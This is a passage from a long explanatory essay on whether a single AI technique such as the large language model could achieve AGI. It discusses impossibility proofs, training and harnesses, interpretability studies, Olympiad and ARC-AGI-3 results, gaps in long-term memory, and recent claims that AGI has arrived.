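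He tests the argument by replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for ImageNet photographs". The proof still works, so it would also show that nobody can learn to label those photographs, but AlexNet learned to do so in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above a certain level.

Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website on language and literature, reports the theorem with the qualification that it holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This matters because practical learners have built-in assumptions, such as those that make some networks good at images. Guerzhoy argues that a successful proof would have to show that no such assumptions could work for human behaviour.

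It is unclear whether the proof can be repaired. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the real task must be at least as hard as the one in their proof, because they made the learner's job easier than it would be in reality. Guerzhoy answers that they also made it harder, by requiring the learner to cope with sources that may have nothing to do with people.

A defender of the proof might instead say that people can follow almost any algorithm, including ones whose output is unlearnable. But people usually need pen and paper for a long calculation. Learning may be much easier if the data includes their working, and if it doesn't, the task may be artificial, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret key. Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands, though he doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable.

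He published the rebuttal in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, where the original also appeared. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation* (Guerzhoy, 2026), a workshop paper, adds another objection. Such proofs usually assume that P ≠ NP, which means, roughly, that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If producing them was intractable and P ≠ NP, something extraordinarily unlikely happened, and Guerzhoy would sooner doubt P ≠ NP.

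This objection is less persuasive than his first. Intractability is about how quickly the work grows as problems get bigger, and evolution produced human intelligence at only one size. But the same point weakens the original claim, because even a sound proof of intractability wouldn't show that a human-scale machine couldn't be built.

### What a decisive proof would need

None of these theorems rules out a single technique, and none provides a practical one. Most give no reason to prefer one technique to many, because a program that combines twenty methods is still one program, subject to the same limits. Ashby's law and the world-model theorem give no reason either, because they concern the information an agent needs, however many methods it uses to get it. Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem would have come closest to distinguishing one technique from many if it had worked, because it concerned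 learning from examples and did not rule out systems whose parts people design by hand.

An impossibility proof would require exact definitions of "single technique" and AGI, and a mathematical description of the problems the world presents. A proof that some practical technique will succeed would need much the same description. Guerzhoy thinks that if anyone ever demonstrates a human-level language system, it will be before anyone proves that such a system is possible.

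## Are today's leading AI systems a single technique?

There is no proof either way, so the best evidence comes from existing AI systems. The most general ones in 2026 are based on large language models. People who think a single technique could achieve AGI can point to the neural network at the centre of these systems, while sceptics can point to everything that companies have added around it.

### How companies make them

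Companies publish few details of their newest models, but the basic recipe is well known. It starts with a neural network whose billions of weights have random values. The network reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. After "She put the kettle on and made a cup of", it might give "tea" a probability of 60%. If the next token is "tea", the error is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. Backpropagation calculates how each weight affects the error, and gradient descent then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. If this raises "tea" to 70%, the error falls to 0.36.

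Companies repeat this over trillions of tokens. To predict the text of both detective stories and physics textbooks well, a network has to learn grammar, facts and at least some reasoning. Many models also learn from images and sound, which engineers convert into a form the same network can process.

A network that only predicts text makes an awkward assistant because it may, for example, continue a question with more questions, as lists of questions are common on web pages. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) divides training into pretraining, which produces a pure next-token predictor, and post-training, which teaches it to act as an assistant. Post-training usually includes good answers for the network to imitate, then reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and gets a score for each. For a letter of apology, the score may come from a second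 network that has learned to predict which of two letters people would prefer. For a maths problem, a program can check the answer.

Suppose the model tries a problem four times and gets it right once. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the average score is 0.25. Training makes the tokens in the successful attempt more likely, because it scored 0.75 above the average, and the tokens in each failed attempt somewhat less likely, because each scored 0.25 below it. The model can thus learn lines of reasoning that nobody wrote out for it.

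Engineers then run the trained model in a harness, ordinary software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Fixing a bug might go like this:

1. The harness gives the model the user's complaint and a list of available tools.
2. The model writes a command to search the code for the faulty function. The harness runs the command and adds the result to the text that the model is reading.
3. The model writes a correction and a command to run the tests. One test fails, and the harness passes back the error message.
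4. The model tries a different correction, and all the tests pass. It saves a note about the cause in a file that it can read in later sessions.

The network still does nothing except produce tokens, some of which the harness treats as commands.

### One network and one way of learning

Prediction and reinforcement learning sound like different techniques, but they change the network in nearly the same way:

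prediction: change in weights ∝ gradient of ln p(next token in the text)

reinforcement: change in weights ∝ A × gradient of ln p(the model's own answer)

Here p is the probability the network gives to the words, and the gradient is the direction of change in the weights that raises ln p fastest. A is the score minus the average, so it was 0.75 for the successful attempt and −0.25 for the others. Practical versions add refinements, such as a limit on how far the model can change at once. But the main differences are who wrote the text and how much each piece counts. In both cases, backpropagation calculates the gradient and the same weights are changed.

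This way of learning has also taken over most of the field. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) describes two waves of unification. From about 2015, neural networks with many layers largely replaced rival methods in research on vision and language. Researchers in the two areas still mostly used different kinds of network until the transformer, a design invented for translation, did better at both. The transformer also spread to speech and protein folding. This didn't yet produce one general system. AlphaFold, for example, is a transformer, but DeepMind trained it only to predict the structure of proteins.

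Fishman and Hancox-Li doubt that this unification shows a path to AGI. They also reject the argument that neural networks must be on the right track because they resemble the brain. In 1998 a researcher listed six features that a biologically inspired network should have at a minimum. The usual artificial networks had two of them at the time and had made little progress toward the other four by 2022. Transformers were not inspired by biology, so Mountcastle's theory of a uniform cortex would give them little support even if it were true.

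### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton made the best-known argument for general methods in his short 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Looking back over 70 years of AI, he argued that general methods that can use more and more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on what people know about a problem. In chess, programs built around human understanding of the game lost to programs that relied on massive search. Much the same happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The lesson is bitter because building in human knowledge usually helps at first, and researchers find it more satisfying.

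Sutton also thought that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, so designers should build in only the methods that can discover this complexity. This is close to the best reading of Wang's remark about complicated environments. However, Sutton named two methods, search and learning, that keep improving with more computation, so he wasn't arguing that one method is enough.

People often cite Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" in support of language models, but Sutton is doubtful about them. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton*, he agreed that the models use massive computation but said they also build in a lot of human knowledge. Adding more of that knowledge improves the models and feels good, which is also how the approaches that lost out in the essay's history usually began. He expects systems that learn from experience to do much better, which would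 make language models another example of what he warned against.

Sutton's more basic complaint is that a system that predicts what a person would say has no goal and gets no feedback in normal use on whether it said the right thing. Patel objected that companies had already given models the goal of solving hard maths problems, and asked why the same approach couldn't work elsewhere. Sutton accepted that such a model has a goal in mathematics, but thought the physical world was different because a learner has to find out the consequences of its actions. He also conceded that starting from human knowledge need not be a mistake in principle, but said it had always turned out badly in practice because researchers get locked into it.

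The complaint about goals is fair for pretraining, but weaker for a model that has also learned from the results of its own attempts. The history is more worrying, because AlphaGo Zero became stronger than its predecessors without any human games, and language models could be overtaken in a similar way. But Sutton would replace one general method with another, not with a collection of methods. If he is right, today's systems depend on the wrong technique, which is also how Wang explains the failures of earlier projects.

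### What the additions contribute

A sceptic can accept that every stage of training uses gradient descent and still count several techniques. Training a model to imitate people and training it to achieve a high score have different aims, and engineers have to decide how much of each to use. The finished product also relies on search engines, databases and programs that do calculations or check answers, none of which were trained by gradient descent.

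Gary Marcus, one of the scientists who rejected the idea of a uniform cortex in 2014, made this case in 2025 and again in 2026. He has long argued for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. In July 2025 he pointed to OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, which could write and run code while working on a problem. The interpreter that runs the code is a symbolic program that follows its rules exactly, while a network only makes the right answer probable. Marcus concluded that companies that bet on larger networks had accidentally vindicated the neurosymbolic approach.

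Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, similarly describes newer models such as o3 as hybrids of search and approximation, unlike GPT-3 in 2020. He divides the tools of AI into these two kinds. Search builds a solution within fixed rules. It is exact and easy to check, but slow when there are many possibilities. Approximation adjusts a model until its outputs roughly fit the data. It handles messy data well but is unreliable. Bennett expects AGI to combine the two because their strengths are complementary.

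DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, another of his examples, clearly combines two techniques. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles, a symbolic program first works through everything that follows from the known facts and gets stuck. A language model then suggests adding the midpoint of the third side, which splits the triangle into two. The symbolic program can then show that the halves match, so the angles must be equal. The symbolic program is essential to the system, and people wrote its rules.

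It is less clear whether o3 is a single technique. Bennett calls it a hybrid because it reasons through a problem in steps before answering. But the same network generates those steps, and it learned to generate useful ones through reinforcement learning. Apart from its tools, o3 has no separate reasoning program like AlphaGeometry's. Bennett's discussion of hybrids and architectures also covers NARS, which Wang regards as a model of the unified approach, so the category is too broad to settle whether a system uses one technique in Wang's sense.

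Marcus's argument is stronger because it concerns real programs outside the network. A network is more reliable at arithmetic with a calculator than without one, but that doesn't show that tools are responsible for most of the progress from one model to the next. To find out, someone would have to give an older model the same tools as a newer one. A code interpreter is no use to a model that can't program, and models learned to program mostly through prediction and reinforcement learning.

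### The core and its tools

Wang distinguished a core from the tools it uses, and imagined a finished NARS serving as an "intelligent operating system" for various programs, or as the mind of a robot. A language model in a harness has a similar role. Its search engine and code interpreter don't need to handle each other's output, because the model takes in both outputs and determines the next step. Engineers can also swap one search engine for another without redesigning the model.

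A core still gets no credit for what its tools do, but the credit is harder to divide when a model writes code. For example, the shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi, one of the puzzles GPS could solve, takes 1,023 moves with ten discs. A language model may make a mistake if it writes out every move, but it can write a program of a few lines that prints them all correctly. The interpreter has no built-in method for solving the puzzle, so the model deserves credit for the method and the interpreter for carrying it out without mistakes. A person who solves an equation with pencil and paper gets similar credit.

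Programs that check answers during training are a different case, because they may be gone by the time the model is used. What the model learned from them remains in its weights, so the ability belongs to the model. The checkers were part of the training environment, like a teacher who marks homework. People still had to build them, however, so human intelligence may still be hidden in the environment.

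Language models don't fit Wang's picture in one important way. NARS keeps learning from experience as it runs, whereas most of a language model's knowledge is in its weights, which the developer normally fixes before release. The model can learn during a conversation that a tool is unreliable, but it will have to learn this again next time unless the harness saves a note. For Wang, a system's intelligence depends on what it can learn to do, so he could accept that the model is a unified core and still consider it a poor one.

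Wang classes ChatGPT as unified, but he also says large companies approach AGI either by extending deep learning or by integrating existing techniques. Putting a model in a harness arguably combines the two approaches.

### How a language model adds two numbers

So far we have treated the network as one thing because one procedure trained it. Researchers can now see part of what happens inside, and it doesn't look like one mechanism. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They compare its training to evolution, which works on simple principles but produces intricate organisms.

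A single artificial neuron is hard to interpret because it usually has several unrelated functions. The researchers therefore trained a substitute, made of 30 million "features", for part of the network. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number that ends in 6. For a given text, they traced which features influenced which others. They then suppressed or replaced features in the original model to see whether its behaviour changed as expected.

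One of their examples was 36 + 59. The model worked on it in two ways at once:

- Some features dealt with rough size. They combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 and gave a total near 92.
- Other features dealt only with the last digit. They combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and gave a total ending in 5.

The rough total, 92, is only approximate, and many numbers end in 5. Together, the rough total and the last digit give the correct answer, 95, because it is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

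When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model output 98, as though it had kept the rough size and added 9 to 9. The explanation is good but incomplete, because when they suppressed the features for the final 9, the model output 91 rather than the 92 that adding 6 to 6 would suggest.

The model describes its method incorrectly. When asked how it got 95, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, as children learn to do at school. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, and learned to do them through a different process.

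The addition features were also active in text that didn't look like arithmetic. In one example, the model had to predict the year in an academic reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. It could get 1995 by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, using the feature that combines a final 6 with a final 9. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, found similar reuse in Llama 3.1 8B. To work out which month is six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts the result back to February.

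Other tasks involved quite different processes. Given a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku went from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, though it also used a shortcut. In about half the rhyming poems the researchers examined, features for a possible last word became active before the model began the line. Their methods gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. These examples show that one network contains several distinct mechanisms, but not how many it has or how typical these are.

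### How the mechanisms share information

Wang's main objection to combining modules was that one module can't be sure what another module's messages mean. The mechanisms in a trained network also have to exchange information, and recent work suggests how they do it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found a set of internal patterns in Claude models that many parts of the network can read and write. They call this set the J-space, after the Jacobian, a table of how much a small change in each input changes each output.

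Each token has a pattern that generally makes the model more likely to write that token at some point. The patterns were found by calculating how a small change in the middle of the network would affect what the model wrote later, and averaging this over a thousand pieces of text. A pattern can be active even if the model never writes its token.

Anthropic reports that replacing one pattern inside a model with another changed the model's answers. In one test, the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, and the pattern for "spider" appeared partway through. Replacing it with the pattern for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The researchers also replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" while the model was answering questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. All four answers changed to the correct ones for China,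 so at least four processes used the same pattern.

But not everything goes through this shared channel. When the researchers showed the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, it identified the language as French and gave Victor Hugo, instead of Gabriel García Márquez, as a famous author who wrote in it. Yet it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. Removing the J-space's most active contents left fluency and simple factual recall mostly intact, but performance on multi-step problems fell almost to zero.

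The J-space emerged during pretraining without anyone at Anthropic designing it, so learning to predict text was enough to produce it, although post-training changed what appeared in it. Minsky and his colleagues had considered making a mind's modules communicate in simplified English. These networks seem to have developed something a little like that, though the messages are numerical patterns rather than sentences.

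The comparison with separate modules is imperfect. Gurnee and colleagues see no obviously separable input processors in the network, and they think their method captures the shared patterns only approximately. Anthropic was also studying its own models, though it invited outside comment. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the study was still changing in May and June 2026, partly in response to their questions. Stanislas Dehaene is a neuroscientist who helped develop the brain theory that inspired the work, so this scrutiny was useful, but it doesn't replace independent replication.

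### What Wang and Minsky each got right

Minsky expected a capable mind to contain many methods, and these networks seem to. They use at least partly different mechanisms to add numbers, plan a rhyme and continue a Spanish passage. He was also right to leave open the possibility of a "baby machine" that would learn its methods. But designers didn't have to build these mechanisms one by one, as they would have to in the systems he recommended.

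Wang was right that a single technique can produce a system with varied behaviour and even varied internal workings. The networks also have one of the advantages he claimed for unified systems. Training adjusts all their mechanisms together to reduce the same error, so they develop compatible ways of passing information and nobody has to translate between them.

Today's leading AI systems also lack another advantage of earlier unified systems, whose builders could use the underlying theory to find out what had gone wrong. The theory of gradient descent explains how a network's weights change, but researchers couldn't learn from it that a network would add numbers by combining a rough total with a last digit. They had to discover that by studying the trained network, much as biologists study an animal.

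A single technique, as defined here, has one learning rule and one theory that explains what the system is doing. Language models fit the first part of this definition well. Training a network by gradient descent is a specific enough approach that it could have failed, and for decades many researchers expected it to. Language models fit the second part less well, because predicting text and earning rewards are two different accounts of the system's objective, and engineers choose the mixture largely by seeing what works.

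| Level of description | What a leading system contains | One technique or several? |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Prediction of data, then success on tasks | Doubtful |
| Learning rule | Gradient descent, with backpropagation, on several objectives | One, if related objectives count as a family |
| Network | Usually a transformer built from repeated layers | Mostly one |
| Learned mechanisms | Separate processes for arithmetic, planning, recall and much else | Many |
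| Deployed system | The network, a harness and outside programs | Several, organised around one core |

"Mostly one" allows for extra parts, such as a separate network that processes images before they reach the main one. Many large models also have sub-networks called "experts", only a few of which run for any given token. These usually share a design and a learning rule, so they aren't separate techniques.

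A large language model is a single technique, though a less tidy one than NARS, when judged by its learning rule, which is the fairest basis for comparing it with GPS and the perceptron. Marcus is right that the complete product combines several techniques. The single technique can therefore be credited with abilities the network has learned, including choosing tools and writing programs, but not with abilities that disappear without a specialised tool.

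## What does the record of today's systems say about the dispute?

If a large language model is a single technique, its abilities show how far one technique has got. The most useful results come from tasks that both a general model and a combination of specialised systems have attempted. Few such tasks exist, and nobody has compared the two approaches in a controlled experiment. The closest available comparison is their results at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

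### The Mathematical Olympiad

The Olympiad is an annual contest for school students. They get two 4.5-hour sessions to write full proofs for six problems, each worth 7 points, so a perfect score is 42.

In 2024 Google DeepMind tried the problems with two specialised systems, AlphaProof and a newer version of the AlphaGeometry hybrid, AlphaGeometry 2. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check every step. It solved three problems and AlphaGeometry 2 solved one, which earned 28 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. According to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*, this took two to three days of computation.

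A year later the company used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a general language model that reasons at length before it answers. It solved five problems perfectly and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that Olympiad coordinators marked the answers by the criteria they used for students. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, said in VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind makes AI history with gold medal win* that the model wrote its proofs in ordinary language directly from the official problems, within the contest's time limit.

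OpenAI announced that its own model had scored 35 points. OpenAI hadn't entered the competition, but Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) says the model worked under the students' rules, without the internet or other tools. Only 67 of the 630 students won gold that year.

In July 2026 two Chinese companies claimed the full 42 points at the maths Olympiad. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) credits the score to Xiaohongshu, the company behind the RedNote app. *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (The Standard) reports the same claim from Huawei.

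This record favours the single technique. Between 2024 and 2025 Google DeepMind dropped the formal language, the human translators, the proof checker and the separate geometry program, and its score went up. Sutton described the same pattern in chess and Go. DeepMind's result shows that a network can write long, rigorous proofs without a symbolic program to check them, at least at this level.

However, Gemini was also a year newer than the earlier system and used a different amount of computing power. Combined systems were improving too. Harmonic, an American company, built Aristotle from a Lean proof search, a language model that reasons informally and a dedicated geometry solver, and it also solved five of the six problems from 2025. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from something both designs shared, such as better language models. The Olympiad results show that a general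 model can match a combination of specialised parts, but not that it is the better design.

Google's general model also had specialist preparation. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes the company's explanation that it trained Gemini on theorem-proving data, gave it a collection of good solutions and added hints on how to approach Olympiad problems. Students prepare in much the same way, and none of this adds a second technique, but the score therefore overstates what an ordinary user would have got from Gemini at the time. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on newly released competitions, found that the models it tried scored below 40% on the same problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* gives the gap less weight, arguing that earlier models already had much of the necessary ability and needed only minor improvements.

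Most of AlphaProof's ability came from a network that learned from rewards, and it continued to train during the contest on variations of the problems it was attempting, so the 2024 result wasn't a pure case of many techniques either. The main difference is that the 2024 system relied on an outside checker while it worked and the other system didn't.

Some evidence suggests that IMO gold no longer requires enormous computing power at the time of the test. In *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, Cline, a company that makes a coding harness, describes running eight models on the 2026 problems and having the proofs graded blind. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30, when gold required 29, and cost 12 cents to run, about 140 times less than Claude Fable 5. This is a vendor's own test, and the 12 cents excludes the cost of training the model. To isolate the effect of the design, someone would have to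 test the same base model on the same computing budget with and without a proof checker.

### Games without instructions

Practice helps with Olympiad problems, and these models had plenty of it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, wanted a test on which practice would help much less. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) introduced a collection of small turn-based games that come with no instructions. The player has to press buttons, work out how the objects behave, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. The games involve no language and require only basic ideas that nearly everyone has, and people could solve all of them.

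Finishing a game isn't enough for a high score. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If a person needs 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%. The human action count at launch came from the second-best of ten first-time players, and later levels counted for more. This scoring is harsh, so a very low score doesn't necessarily mean a model solved almost nothing. Even so, the leading models did badly. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%.

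Less than six months later, ARC Prize ran the test on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores on a private set of games and the cost of each run. ARC Prize used two harnesses and varied how much reasoning the model did.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
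|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI built for its models. These features preserve the model's reasoning between requests, and when the record gets too long, they compress the older part instead of cutting it off.

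### How much credit does the model deserve?

Astra's weights were the same in both cases, so the extra 37 points came from the harness. But a harness might contain strategies that people wrote for particular games, in which case those people deserve much of the credit. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness made for that game, then 0% on an unfamiliar one.

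The Provider Adapter contains no such strategies. Chollet makes roughly this distinction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for the test.

Playing with the Standard harness is a bit like forgetting your thoughts after every move and relying on a notebook. The human players didn't have to do this, so the Provider Adapter arguably gives the fairer comparison with people, while the Standard harness gives the fairer comparison between companies. The table suggests that forgetting was a large part of the problem. With the Standard harness, Astra's score depended heavily on how much it reasoned, but with its earlier reasoning available, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. The Provider Adapter also used 49% fewer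 tokens on the games that both harnesses solved.

Memory alone doesn't explain Astra's improvement over earlier models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the proper comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with that 7.8% is wrong because the two scores came from different harnesses. When OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol with its own memory features, that model scored 38.3%, still far behind Astra.

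Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the team's harness raised Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%. If the result holds up, it would complicate the point above, because a good harness could then make up nearly all the difference between Astra and an older model. The team was testing its own product, though, so the figure needs independent confirmation before it can be treated as strong evidence.

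Astra still scored 62.7% without the Provider Adapter, which isn't specialised for these games. So the model itself works out the rules and makes plans, while keeping track of a long game depends on both the model and the harness.

### Notes that look like symbols

In its notes, Astra invented a shorthand for each game, recording where the objects were, how they affected each other and which actions to take in what order. One plan was to extend one coloured mechanism to length 3 and then retract another to length 2. The foundation also let Astra write and run code in a different harness, called PRO-LONG. For a maze with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat, a third to predict the guards' patrols and a fourth to compare the predictions with what happened.

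Gary Marcus had argued that companies were adopting the neurosymbolic approach by accident. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls it "extraordinarily" vindicating that an OpenAI product builds and manipulates symbolic models of the world, but he also says that nobody knows how robust this ability is.

Marcus has a good case that intelligent systems benefit from explicit symbols. But in the runs with the Standard harness, Astra apparently wrote its own symbols, without a hand-built symbolic program to interpret them. If so, one trained network developed a second method, much as Minsky's "baby machine" was supposed to. OpenAI hasn't said enough about how Astra works for outsiders to be sure, a complaint Marcus also makes.

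### Ten abilities and a zero

The Olympiad and ARC-AGI-3 each cover few kinds of ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much broader test. It defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the range and skill of a well-educated adult. It scores an AI on ten abilities taken from a standard theory of human intelligence, each worth 10 points, and 100 points would mean AGI.

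| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These are the latest scores on Hendrycks and colleagues' website, which in August 2026 still covered only GPT-4 and GPT-5. They are therefore out of date for the best systems, but they show how the abilities improved. Seven of the ten abilities rose between the two models, by a total of 30 points, while the score for storing memories stayed at zero.

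The storage test measures whether a system can recall things like the name of someone it met yesterday, the ending of a draft novel it read yesterday, or a balance sheet format that colleagues agreed on earlier in the week. Most people find this easy. A language model can do it only if the information is still in the text it is reading or the harness looks it up.

Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". A model with a very long working memory can reread an entire codebase each time, but this is slow and expensive, and it doesn't scale to weeks of experience. Internet search can likewise hide a model's tendency to recall facts incorrectly. *Continual Learning*, an essay on the same problem, gives the example of a household robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week.

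The equal weights make this gap seem small. Reynolds (2025) observes in *From Checklists to Clusters* that a system could earn nine points for being fast and lose only ten for being unable to remember anything new. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) tries averages that don't let a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another, including the geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product. GPT-5 scored 67% for the fluency of its memory retrieval and 0% for avoiding invented facts, which gives an ordinary average of 33.5% and a geometric mean of practically zero. A strict geometric mean of all ten abilities would give GPT-5 a score of zero because of its memory. That seems too harsh for such a capable model, but 57% is surely too generous if it is taken to mean that GPT-5 was more than halfway to replacing a colleague.

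### Does memory need a second technique?

Most of the other gaps look like they could be closed with more of the same methods. Adam Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, and the writer Laura Hiscott review them in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025). On one set of spatial reasoning problems, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in 2025, while people average 88.9%. On a test of remembering one's way around a space, the same two models scored 38.8% and 59.7%. Models also did 15 to 40 points better on a visual IQ test when the pictures were described in words, which suggests that they had more trouble seeing than reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close nearly all of these gaps.

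They make an exception for storing memories, which they think will require a breakthrough about as big as the reasoning models of 2024, but not as big as the transformer.

The zero is awkward for the view that making models larger will be enough, and the way networks learn gives a specific reason to suspect that memory needs another mechanism. When engineers train a network on new material alone, gradient descent changes weights that its older knowledge also depends on, so the network may lose old abilities as it gains new ones. Researchers have called this catastrophic forgetting since the late 1980s. Mixing old examples in with the new ones helps, but doing this after every conversation would take a lot of computation. In 1995 James McClelland and two colleagues argued that the brain avoids the problem by having two systems. The hippocampus stores an event quickly, then the cortex learns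 from it slowly. This would explain why Henry Molaison could practise a skill but not remember having practised it.

It's a much better argument for several techniques than the failure of GPS, because it names a mechanism and explains what goes wrong without it. Whether the argument succeeds depends on how someone eventually solves the problem:

- Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a small add-on set of weights that continues to change as the model gains experience. If gradient descent trains these weights too, the system still has one learning rule.
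- Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in August 2025 that a model might update its weights while it reads. This would also keep the same learning rule.
- Engineers could build a separate store, with its own rules for what to keep, combine and forget. If the system couldn't remember without those rules, sceptics could fairly count them as a second technique.

Astra's notes are somewhere between a learned memory and a separate store. The harness only saves the text, but the model has learned what is worth writing down. Such notes can preserve a fact or a plan, but they seem less suited to a skill like recognising a new bird by its song, since people usually can't put all of such a skill into words. Researchers haven't shown that any of these solutions gives a model anything like a person's ability to learn over months.

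### Has AGI already arrived?

Some people thought Astra had settled the larger question. Greg Brockman of OpenAI called it AGI, and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, then announced on 6 September 2026 that AGI had arrived. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* notes that Huang didn't define the term. Nvidia sells the chips these models run on, so he has an interest in the claim.

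ARC Prize, which ran the test, disagreed. It had said from the start that a top score on ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't prove AGI, and it repeated this after Astra's result. The test's games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of what people have to deal with. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra did well on one kind of efficiency, since with the Provider Adapter it used fewer actions than the median human participant on 96% of levels. The participants were members of the public who hadn't been chosen for their skill at puzzles. But the games cover only a small part of "any skill", and Mike Knoop, the foundation's other co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

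Marcus also denies that Astra is AGI. He expects it to have many problems with open-ended, real-world tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. He would like to see it try ten tasks from a bet he made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024. As far as he knew in September 2026, no AI had managed any of them. Forrester, a consultancy, accuses him of changing his standard for AGI, because he had helped write the ten-ability definition and some of the tasks in the bet look more like tests of superintelligence. The complaint is reasonable, since one task is to make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, which hardly any well-educated adult could do.

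OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. EconoTimes (2026) noted in late October that OpenAI had published no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of professional tasks. So OpenAI hadn't shown that Astra meets the company's own definition of AGI.

The available tests also measure different things. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, approves of the ten abilities because psychologists settled on them in advance, so a company can't pass by excelling only at the few that suit its system. But it points out that the definition doesn't require a system to transfer what it knows to new conditions. ARC-AGI-3 does test adaptation to new situations, but only within a narrow format. Astra has an excellent score for adapting to new situations but so far has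 no published score for the breadth of its abilities.

If AGI only means a machine that can attempt problems in nearly every domain, today's best models arguably qualify, as does NARS, though the models get far better results. But they haven't demonstrated what most people mean by the term, which is reliable competence across nearly all domains. For example, a model that can't remember last week's work would struggle in most jobs, even if it were very good at mathematics.

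### What the experts expect

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics, in which 76% considered it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The question was about *current* approaches, so someone who expects a different single technique to succeed, as Wang and Sutton do, could have given the same answer as the sceptics about single techniques who often cite the survey. It also came out before the Olympiad golds and well before Astra, so some respondents may have changed their minds.

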